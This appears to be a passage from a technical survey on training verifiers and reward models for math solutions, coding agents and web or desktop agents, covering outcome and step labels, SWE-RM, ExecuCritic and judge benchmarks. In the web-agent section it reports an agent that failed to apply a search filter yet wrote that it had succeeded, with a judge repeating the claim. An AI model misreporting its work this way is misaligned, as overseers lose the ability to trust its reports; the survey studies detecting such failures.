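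The objection to prejudgement applies to evaluators with little change. A teacher that grades a patch by reading it is prejudging it, and a student trained on those grades will tend to copy the teacher's consistent mistakes. The claim that the teacher sets a ceiling on the student is less certain for evaluators, because a student doesn't have to copy its teacher's random mistakes.

Silver and Sutton also argue that any fixed procedure for generating training data falls behind as the agent improves. A fixed evaluator falls behind too, because a stronger policy makes mistakes that weren't in the evaluator's training data. A developer can collect new labels from a teacher model or an answer check, but only the teacher's labels get worse when the policy's work becomes too hard for it to evaluate.

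Their most doubtful premise is that grounded signals are plentiful. They list dozens, including sales, exam results and energy consumption. But training an evaluator requires a signal that shows whether one particular output was good, and a month's sales figures rarely show whether one email was good. *Echo* (2026) says agents in open-world settings have no automatic way to tell whether an action met its goal, and calls this a fundamental challenge. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also starts from a lack of reliable rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that even in math and coding, people usually write the answer key or the test suite. A label from an answer check therefore still depends on a person having got the answer right, even though it involves no opinion about the method.

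The argument also leaves out a difficulty specific to evaluators. Silver and Sutton's agents keep receiving rewards from the world, so they can keep correcting themselves. A verifier is most useful when nobody knows the answer yet, so the developer has to train it on problems with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to problems without them. Silver and Sutton would still need an evaluator, since they suggest using a neural network to turn the agent's interactions with its user and environment into a reward, and adjusting that network to the user's feedback.

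### Labeling a whole solution by its answer

The basic method for math predates this argument. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project that began by collecting 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps. This collection, GSM8K, became a standard benchmark. The team used 7,500 of the problems for training.

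They first fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3 family to write solutions, stopping after two passes through the data because further training made its solutions too similar to each other. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, or 750,000 in all. Each solution got a positive label if its final answer was correct and a negative one if not. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label from the problem and solution. To answer new problems, they used best-of-N with 100 solutions.

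With this method, a pair of 6-billion-parameter models did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to solve the problems and gave one answer to each. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to that from making the model 30 times larger. By a rough count, though, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

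The verifier predicted the label after every token of the solution, not only at the end. This was harder to learn but eventually worked better, perhaps because the verifier had to use the reasoning rather than memorize the right answers. With a small training set, the verifier didn't help.

Other results suggest that the verifier's checking was fairly shallow. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that verifiers often relied on rough cues. Accuracy rose as the small verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then fell. The researchers thought a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Letting the top few solutions vote on the answer helped, with about three to five voting when there were 100.

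They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still get a positive label. A negative label, like a failed test run, doesn't show where the mistake is.

### Labeling each step by what follows it

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived step labels from the same answer key. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they used Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model they called the completer finished the solution several times from that step.

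Suppose that *N* completions from step *i* end in the answers *a*₁, …, *a*_N, and that the known answer is *a*\*. The step can then get either of two labels:

- hard label: *y*ᵢ = 1 if at least one *a*ⱼ equals *a*\*, and 0 otherwise
- soft label: *y*ᵢ = (number of *a*ⱼ equal to *a*\*) / *N*

The verifier gives each step a score *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. For a solution with *K* steps, the training loss is

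*L* = −Σ [*y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all *K* steps. With hard labels, this pushes the score toward 1 for steps labeled correct and toward 0 for the rest. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the score equals the share of completions that succeeded.

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and built a dataset of about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained the verifier on hard labels, mainly because these were easier to implement, and gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. They compared it with a verifier trained on outcome labels, using each to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and to provide the reward for training Mistral-7B.

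| Use and benchmark | Neither verifier | Outcome labels | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a solution, GSM8K | 88.2% (majority vote) | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Choosing a solution, MATH | 45.4% (majority vote) | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Current models score far higher, but the differences are still informative. On GSM8K, outcome labels alone produced most of the improvement in choosing a solution. On MATH, outcome labels produced no improvement, while step labels added 1.6 percentage points to the majority vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that step labels matter more on MATH because its solutions are longer. In reinforcement learning, outcome labels accounted for a little over 60% of the gain on both benchmarks. Step labels helped, but a developer with only outcome labels would have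 got much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

### A worked example

A club needs 60 pens, which come in packs of 12 at $9 a pack, and the shop takes 20% off the total. The correct price is $36. A model writes the four-step solution below, and a completer finishes it eight times from each step.

| Step | Correct completions | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
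| 2. 5 × $9 = $45 | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3. 20% of $45 is $8 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4. $45 − $8 = $37 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step three is wrong, because 20% of $45 is $9. Seven completions subtract $8 and get $37, but one recalculates the discount and gets $36. That one success gives step three a positive hard label. The first negative hard label falls on step four, where the subtraction is correct.

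Training on these hard labels penalizes a verifier for accurate scores. If it gives step three a score of 0.1, its loss on that step is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. With the soft label, the loss for the same score is only 0.38, close to the lowest possible.

More completions make the problem with hard labels worse. If each completion from a wrong step has a 1 in 8 chance of recovering, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/8)ᴺ, which is 41% for four completions, 66% for eight and 88% for sixteen. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand and found that their hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions but less often with more, probably for this reason. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew.

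Developers still use hard labels with many completions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a public dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, where each step was labeled by the hard rule with 16 completions. They trained verifiers on different quarters of it. Training on the solutions with the lowest success rates produced worse verifiers than training on solutions chosen for containing both positive and negative steps, although both sets had about the same share of negative labels. The researchers attribute the difference to steps like step three above, which have a positive label but only a few lucky successes.

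Soft labels have a different weakness, which is that a low or falling score doesn't always mean the step is wrong. In the example, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.625 at step two, even though that step is correct. With eight completions, a success rate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.16, so this drop could easily be chance. A correct step in a very hard problem may also get a soft label of 0.125, the same as the wrong step here. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that Monte Carlo labels of either type estimate future success, not whether the step is correct. They found that verifiers located errors better when trained on labels from a strong model or from people.

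The change in score from one step to the next may be more useful than the score itself. Process advantage verifiers, an earlier method that *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses for comparison, add a term for how much each step changes a second model's chance of success. If the second model had the success rates in the table, step three would stand out, because its chance of success would fall by 0.5 there, compared with 0.125 at steps two and four.

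Experiments haven't settled whether hard or soft labels are better. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on each. Zhang and colleagues found none either until they discarded the solutions where another model disagreed with the labels about the location of the error. Hard labels then did much better, probably because the filter had removed most of the false positives. Without such a filter, soft labels look safer, since they at least record when a step nearly always led to a wrong answer.

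*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that Monte Carlo labels also depend heavily on the model that writes the completions, and that wrong steps look better than they are when that model corrects itself. A model that always rechecked the arithmetic might recover from the mistake in step three in seven of eight completions, and then even the soft label would look like a correct step's. Recent reasoning models often check their own work, so this problem is probably more common now than in 2023.

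### What step labels cost

An outcome label requires one comparison with the answer key. Labeling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, at eight per step, and each completion may be several steps long. The dataset that Li and colleagues studied required about 51 million completions.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that reduces this computation. Its first idea is to use binary search instead of testing every step, since training a verifier requires labels only up to the first error. For a ten-step solution with a wrong answer, OmegaPRM starts by running eight completions from step five. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It keeps halving the range until one step is left. Ten steps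 need three or four rounds, or 24 to 32 completions instead of 80. In general, the number of completions grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*, where *k* is the number of completions per test and *M* is the number of steps.

The search uses the same rule as the hard label, so it can make the same mistake. In the example of the pens, it would test step two, find five successes and move to the second half. It would then test step three, find one success and conclude that the error was in step four. Luo and colleagues reduced the effect of this mistake by training on soft labels, so step three would still get a label of 0.125. In their small test, a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

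OmegaPRM also saves every completion. Each one is a full solution that shares its first steps with others, so together they form a tree, and the search can start again from any completion that ended in a wrong answer. To choose the next one, OmegaPRM gives each candidate a value

*Q* = α^(1 − *MC*) · β^(*length*/*L*)

where *MC* is the share of completions that succeeded from the point where the candidate branched off, and *length* is the candidate's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and *L* to 500. A wrong 500-token completion from a point with a success rate of 0.75 has a value of 0.76, while one from a point with a success rate of 0.125 has a value of 0.49. The method therefore favors mistakes that the model usually avoids, which Luo and colleagues expected to be the most useful ones for a verifier to learn from. It also adds a bonus for parts of the tree that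 it has rarely visited.

With the same amount of computation, testing every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. The larger set probably contains much less than 75 times as much information, because many of its labels come from the same problems and share early steps. Luo and colleagues kept only a tenth of OmegaPRM's labels for training. Li and colleagues later found similar redundancy in their image dataset, where a well-chosen 10% of the solutions trained a verifier as well as the whole set.

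The verifier also improved much less than the amount of data increased. On 500 MATH problems, a majority vote among 64 solutions from Google's Gemini Pro reached 67.2%, and adding the verifier raised this to 69.4%, a gain of 2.2 percentage points. The rise from 51% to 69.4% given in the paper's summary includes the gain from majority voting. For Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, the verifier added 3.5 points. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's public data added nothing for Gemini Pro and 2.7 points for Gemma. Others have since adopted tree search, and *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers math problems that include images, calls it the most effective way to produce step labels.

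Lee and colleagues avoid nearly all the completions. Their method measures how much a step changes the probability that a model gives to the known answer *A*, compared with several wrong answers *A*′:

reward = log [*P*(*A* | question, step) / *P*(*A* | question)] − average of log [*P*(*A*′ | question, step) / *P*(*A*′ | question)]

Suppose step three lowers the probability of $36 from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the probability of $37 from 0.1 to 0.4. If $37 is the only wrong answer used, the reward is ln(1/3) − ln 4, or about −2.5, which is strongly negative. The full method uses four wrong answers, averages over several prompts, and then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

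This labeling method took 84% less time than Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting verifier scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step verification, compared with 38.8 for the Monte Carlo verifier. The rewards were noisy for the first step of a solution. Using a Monte Carlo label for that step raised the score to 60.7, with labeling taking 30% of the usual time.

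This saving makes the labels depend more on a model's judgment. In Monte Carlo estimation, a step gets credit only if the completer reaches the correct answer from it. Here, the step only has to raise the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The answer key still provides the target, but the model's probabilities determine how much credit each step gets.

### Known answers and occasional success

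All these methods need enough problems with known answers to train on. Paid writers wrote GSM8K's problems, and when other workers solved them again, they disagreed with 1.7% of the answers, even after a round of corrections. That error rate is low compared with the 14% of hard labels that Wang and colleagues found to be wrong, so in math, most of the noise in step labels comes from the completions rather than the answer key.

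The completer must also succeed sometimes, but not always. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing a hard problem from a correct step, all eight completions will fail 92% of the time, and the correct step will get a label of 0. If it nearly always succeeds, wrong steps get positive labels too. Luo and colleagues therefore had their model try each of 12,000 training problems 32 times, and discarded those it always solved or never solved. The hardest problems, on which a verifier would be most valuable, are the most likely to be discarded.

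Wang and colleagues also got clearly worse labels when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data, so their 86% accuracy may be too high an estimate for new problems.

As a policy improves, the problems useful for training it get harder, and the old verifier may no longer be good enough to judge its solutions. Wang and colleagues used their verifier to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems, which gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After they trained the model with the same verifier as the reward, choosing with the verifier gave 41.1% and a majority vote gave 42.3%. On GSM8K the verifier stayed one point ahead. They concluded that the stronger model needed a better verifier, and suggested repeating the process in rounds.

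The same answer key can provide labels for every round, as one would expect from Silver and Sutton's argument. But a stronger completer also recovers from more wrong steps, so the developer has to move to harder problems, which need new answer keys.

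## Learning to judge coding and web agents from what happened

A developer needs an answer key to label a solution to a math problem, but labeling the work of an agent, a model that acts through a terminal, a browser or a desktop, requires a way to check the state the agent leaves behind. For a coding agent, the developer can run tests on the changed program. For agents that use graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, mention checking the web address the agent reached, changes to the page's structure and whether a database transaction was confirmed. They warn that ambiguous goals and hidden state limit such checks.

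Developers already run these checks when they train or benchmark agents. Each attempt produces a trajectory, a record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one, and the check labels it a success or a failure. A company that has run its agent a hundred thousand times therefore already has that many labeled examples for training an evaluator.

### From trajectories to a verifier

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early verifier of this kind in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They collected 2,438 real programming tasks from 11 open-source Python projects, each with the original request, the code as it stood at the time and runnable tests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a fine-tuned Qwen model attempted the tasks, and the tests determined which attempts succeeded. Of the successful attempts, 1,318 were short enough to train on. Pan and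 colleagues added the same number of failures, so a verifier that always predicted failure would be right only half the time.

They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a task and a trajectory and answer YES or NO. Its score for a trajectory is

*r* = *P*(YES) / (*P*(YES) + *P*(NO))

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. The training target is a single word, with no written reasons to imitate, and the finished verifier doesn't run any code.

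They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues checked by people. Their agent solved 20.6% of the issues in one attempt. With 16 attempts per issue, at least one attempt was right for 42.8% of the issues, and the attempt with the highest verifier score was right for 32.0%. Choosing attempts by verifier score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

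A verifier trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude leveled off at around 22%, while one also trained on the agent's own attempts reached 27% with eight attempts to choose from, probably because the agent makes mistakes the stronger models don't. Easy tasks can also dominate the training data because agents solve them repeatedly, so for a second type of agent, Pan and colleagues kept at most two successes per task.

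Developers still use this approach. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that training on coding trajectories raised a 30-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 57% to 78%.

### Why train a verifier when tests exist

Most programming tasks don't come with tests that are ready to run. Pan and colleagues started with 64,689 GitHub issues and prepared working environments for fewer than 4% of them, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature rarely has a test for it either.

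Tests also give only one bit of information per attempt, so a patch that is one typo away from working gets the same result as a patch that edits the wrong file. Running the tests can be slow because each attempt may need its own copy of the project and its dependencies. A verifier can score any trajectory in one pass and can rank one failed attempt above another.

Verifiers that don't run the code are less reliable. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that they can respond to surface features such as style instead of whether the patch works. But a trajectory contains some evidence from execution, because it includes the output of every command the agent ran. If the agent reproduced the bug, applied its patch and showed that the bug was gone, the verifier can read the output from each step.

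### SWE-RM

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of verifier on far more data. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on tasks from four public collections, including SWE-Gym, and gathered over 400,000 trajectories. About 100,000 of these, from roughly 170 projects, were usable. They labelled the trajectories using tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because these often had unfair tests or incomplete descriptions, though this must also have removed some that were simply hard.

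The verifier is a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It can read 256,000 tokens. When limited to 32,000, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and using it to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max raised the success rate only from 67.0% for a single attempt to 67.4%. With the full length, the rate was 74.4%.

The final version raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified to 74.6% and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's from 51.6% to 62.0%. When SWE-Gym's verifier chose among the same attempts, the two models scored 65.4% and 51.2%, slightly worse than with a single attempt. That verifier's input is limited to 32,000 tokens, which probably explains much of the difference.

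#### Beyond best-of-N

Shum and colleagues also found that a verifier can do well at best-of-N selection and still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Two of their early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse. Best-of-N depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

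They therefore added two measures. The first is AUC, the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is expected calibration error, which measures whether a score of 0.7 really means a 70% chance of success. They sorted the trajectories into ten bins by score and computed

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |*acc*ₘ − *conf*ₘ|

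where *n*ₘ is the number of trajectories in bin *m*, *n* is the total, *acc*ₘ is the share of the bin that succeeded and *conf*ₘ is its average score. If trajectories scored around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, their bin adds 0.3 times its share of the data. The verifier that made training collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other's and a calibration error about three times as large.

This comparison doesn't clearly show which of the two faults did the damage. Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that calibrated scores produce the same average update to the policy as the true labels would, but this doesn't hold in general. A verifier that gave every attempt the policy's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it. They also trained with a variant of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, so a verifier that overrated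 every attempt by the same amount would do no harm. Separating good attempts from bad ones is therefore probably more important than calibration.

AUC doesn't predict how well a verifier selects attempts either. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783, but the attempts they picked succeeded 51.2% and 62.0% of the time, respectively. Scoring a few failed attempts far too highly hardly changes the AUC, but it can make the verifier pick one of those failures when it chooses the best of 32 attempts.

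The ratio of successes to failures in the training data had a large effect on the verifier's calibration but little effect on selection. With two successes for every failure, the calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.121 and best-of-32 reached 71.0%. With eight failures for every success, the error rose to 0.541 and best-of-32 was still 70.6%. Much of the increase in error may come from base rates. In the second case, 11% of the training examples were successes, so the verifier learned to predict few, but the model it was scoring succeeded 67% of the time. If that is right, a verifier's calibration will also change as the model it scores improves.

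#### Using it as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined the verifier with the tests. An attempt's reward was its verifier score, plus 1 if it passed the tests, or minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. Since the verifier score lies between 0 and 1, a failed patch could not get a higher reward than one that passed, and the score affected the ranking only among attempts with the same test result. This helps most when every attempt at a task fails, because tests alone then give each attempt an advantage of zero, while the combined reward can still favor the attempt that came closest.

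The combined reward produced a model that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The verifier alone gave faster progress early on but a weaker result at the end. Three percentage points is only 15 issues, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
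|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The second row matters most for tasks without tests, because it shows that a verifier can replace tests during training with almost no loss in performance on these benchmarks. The last row shows the danger of replacing them. Its verifier had trained on 5,000 trajectories from a single collection, which is still nearly twice as many as SWE-Gym's.

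### A coder and a critic that learn from the same test runs

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the verifier, called a critic, alongside the coding model so that the critic doesn't fall behind. Both are small sets of added weights on the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each problem, the coding model writes eight programs, and a sandbox tests them. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and then predicts whether it passed. Training rewards the critic for predicting correctly, scoring passing programs clearly above failing ones, and naming the right type of failure, such as a timeout or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

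The coder's training uses the critic's score only as far as the critic agrees with the tests on that problem. Each program's advantage is

*Ã* = *A* + αρ*S*

where *A* is the usual GRPO advantage from the test results, *S* is the critic's score standardized in the same way, α is 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for the group.

Suppose two of four programs pass, and the critic scores the passing ones 0.9 and 0.6 and the failing ones 0.5 and 0.2. The tests alone give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The standardized critic scores are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, and ρ is about 0.89, so the final advantages are about 1.63, 1.09, −1.09 and −1.63. The coder therefore learns more from the passing program scored 0.9 than from the one scored 0.6. If the critic's scores are unrelated to the test results, ρ is near zero and the critic has almost no influence.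 If the critic ranks failures above successes, ρ is negative and a higher critic score lowers a program's advantage.

This protects the coder from a bad critic but also limits how much a good one can help. When all eight programs fail, their test results don't differ, so the critic's scores have nothing to agree with and presumably have no influence on the problems where SWE-RM's combined reward helps most. The critic also gives each program a single score, so every token still gets the same credit, even though Cao and He present their method as a way to assign credit within a program, where one wrong condition can cause the failure.

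Reinforcement learning on test results alone averaged 44.9% across six programming benchmarks, and the method raised this to 48.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, it raised the share solved from 14.6% to 18.3%. Fixing ρ at 1, so that the critic always counted in full, gave an average of 46.0% and solved 15.8% of SWE-bench Lite, which suggests that checking the critic against the tests accounts for much of the gain. Some of the rest comes from letting the critic's diagnosis guide up to three rounds of attempts at test time, since the average was 46.9% with one round. The method still needs tests for every training problem, and the initial critic training could include critiques from a stronger model.

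### Web agents and the trouble with success checks

The labels are harder to trust for web agents, because a web task can often succeed in several ways. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 trajectories of agents based on four models attempting tasks from five benchmarks. When a second expert reviewed some of the same trajectories, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The researchers also compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 judges, all prompted language models without special training, and with the benchmarks' own hand-written checks.

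None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each judge accepted were failures. The hand-written checks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. For every 100 real successes, the checks accepted 56, along with about 11 failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83, along with about 36 failures.

The checks are often too literal. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the check accepted only the park's name. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the Qwen2.5-VL agent had a success rate of 29.5% and the GPT-4o agent 25.6% under the checks, while the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%. A verifier trained on these checks would learn to reject many good trajectories. Faulty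 tests cause similar problems in coding.

The judges had the opposite weakness and tended to accept the agent's account. In one case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it.

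#### A better judge without training

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on about 2,000 lines of prompts, with no training of its own. The system first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behavior can't influence them. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones and scores the criteria, giving the screenshots priority over the agent's claims. A separate step checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an added warranty. The system returns a score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted, because an agent that works well may still be blocked by a login page.

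On 140 trajectories labeled by in-house experts, the system's verdicts on success agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.64, and it accepted 1% of the failures. On 106 trajectories labeled by outside annotators, kappa was 0.58 and it accepted 8% of the failures. Two older judges did worse on this second set, where WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.13 and WebJudge had 0.26. Their kappas rose only to 0.36 and 0.31 when they also used GPT-5.2, so the design seems to matter more than the underlying model.

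Rosset and colleagues conclude that their system agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this depends on whether one uses the verdicts people gave before or after seeing the system's. The outside annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57. Their kappa with the system was 0.39 before they saw its verdict and 0.63 after they read its reasoning, with nearly all the changed verdicts going from success to failure. The system had probably found real mistakes that the annotators had missed, but a detailed explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong.

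The Universal Verifier is also strict: in both sets, it rejected almost a third of the trajectories that people accepted. Some of these rejections reflect different views of what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had accepted and considered 8 of them failures. Examining so many screenshots takes many calls to a large model, so the system is probably better suited to labeling training data than to scoring every attempt in reinforcement learning.

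### Letting the judge inspect the result

A judge that reads only the trajectory can't see anything the agent didn't display, such as the contents of a saved file. An Agent-as-a-Judge has access to the environment, so it can open the file.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to tools helps a judge. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database management, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. For search tasks, the judge could look things up itself. Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools but above GPT-5 mini with tools.

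The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks, at 31 and 25 points, and small for database tasks, at 2 and 6 points. More interaction helped, but more reasoning didn't always help, since GPT-5 mini did better at medium reasoning effort than at high.

A judge that always answers "success" would have an F1 of about 67 on the file and database trajectories, because roughly half of them are successes. GPT-5 mini scored about the same even with tools, at 67.5 and 67.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 did somewhat better, scoring close to 73 on both.

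A judge with tools also has to decide what to check. In one example from *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a presentation needs notes on every slide, so one slide without notes is enough to show that the agent failed. GPT-5.4, prompted to verify the task, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to make these decisions, with a second model carrying out the checks. The judge first learned to imitate a stronger model's verifications, using only those whose verdict matched the task's own check. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where verdicts reached without inspecting anything earned higher rewards if correct and larger penalties if wrong. Ordinary GRPO would compare several verifications of the same final state, but inspecting an application can change its state, and replaying the agent's actions may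 not restore it. The researchers therefore allowed one verification per state and compared rewards across different tasks.

On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark whose tasks the judge trained on, it agreed with the official result 74.1% of the time without inspecting anything and 82.0% when it could inspect the state up to twice. Prompted GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% with the same tools. The small judge did better than GPT-5.4 on mobile tasks it hadn't trained on, scoring 77.5% against at most 66.3%. On web tasks it reached only 62.8%, compared with 58.5% for GPT-5.4.

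Better verdicts led to a slightly better agent. An agent trained with this judge as the reward solved 47.1% of 280 desktop tasks within four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. When the same judge was prompted but not trained, the agent solved 45.7%, or four fewer tasks.

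## Methods that use both sources, or neither

In *VeriCUA*, Wang and colleagues first trained a small desktop judge to imitate a stronger model's verifications, then trained it on the results of the tasks' own checks. Other recent evaluators combine the two sources in the same order, because test results don't explain why an attempt succeeded or failed and the stronger model's verdicts may be wrong. A developer can use a few thousand of the stronger model's explanations to teach the evaluator how to reason about an attempt, then use many more test results to correct the evaluator's verdicts.

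### SWE-Critix

*SWE-Critix* follows this plan for coding agents. It draws its data from a public collection of 258,000 trajectories, in which a Qwen coding model attempted 51,000 issues and tests determined the results. The researchers discarded trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens or without a patch, and set aside a fifth of the issues for testing.

They took training issues that the agent had solved in some attempts but not in others, and picked one successful and one failed attempt at each. The teacher, GPT-5.5, compared the two, summarized what the agent did in each, classified its mistakes and explained why one attempt succeeded and the other failed. In the example of the online shop that shows ten items per page, a failed patch that computes `total // 10 + 1` and a successful one that rounds `total / 10` up give different results only when the total is a multiple of ten, so comparing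 them helps locate the bug.

The finished verifier sees one attempt at a time, so the researchers adapted each explanation to fit one. Some of the reasons may still depend on the other attempt, which would teach the verifier to state conclusions it couldn't have reached from the attempt it sees. The explanations covered 10,390 trajectories, or 8.7% of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters to write the explanation and then the verdict. The verdict always came from the tests, so GPT-5.5 contributed only the reasons.

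The other 91.3% of the data had test results but no explanations, and the researchers used it for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The verifier wrote eight judgments of each trajectory. A judgment earned +1 if its verdict matched the test result and −1 if it didn't, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. This stage took 533 hours on 128 chips, while fine-tuning took about 15 hours on 128 slightly older chips.

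On 43,445 test trajectories, accuracy was 57% for the original model, 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. But two-thirds of these trajectories were successes, so a verifier that always answered "success" would also score 66%. The original model came close to doing this, rejecting only 68 trajectories, but it scored lower because many of its responses contained no readable verdict.

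| Source of the tasks | Always "success" | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Failures rejected by the final verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 66.1% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 61% |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77% |
| R2E-Gym | 67.8% | 51.8% | 62.4% | 52% |
| All | 66.2% | 65.6% | 78.1% | 64% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to reject 62% of the failures, but the model also rejected a third of the successes. Measured by accuracy alone, fine-tuning seems only to have made the verdicts readable. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for a constant answer, was 0.28 after fine-tuning and 0.50 after reinforcement learning, so the two stages contributed about equally.

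On R2E-Gym, the final verifier was less accurate than always giving the same answer, at 62% against 68%. Its kappa was 0.18, so its verdicts carried a little information. The researchers suggest that this collection supplied too little training data. They had also balanced successes and failures in training, which probably made the verifier reject too often on a test set with two successes for every failure. The same mismatch applies to all three collections, so it doesn't explain why R2E-Gym was so much harder.

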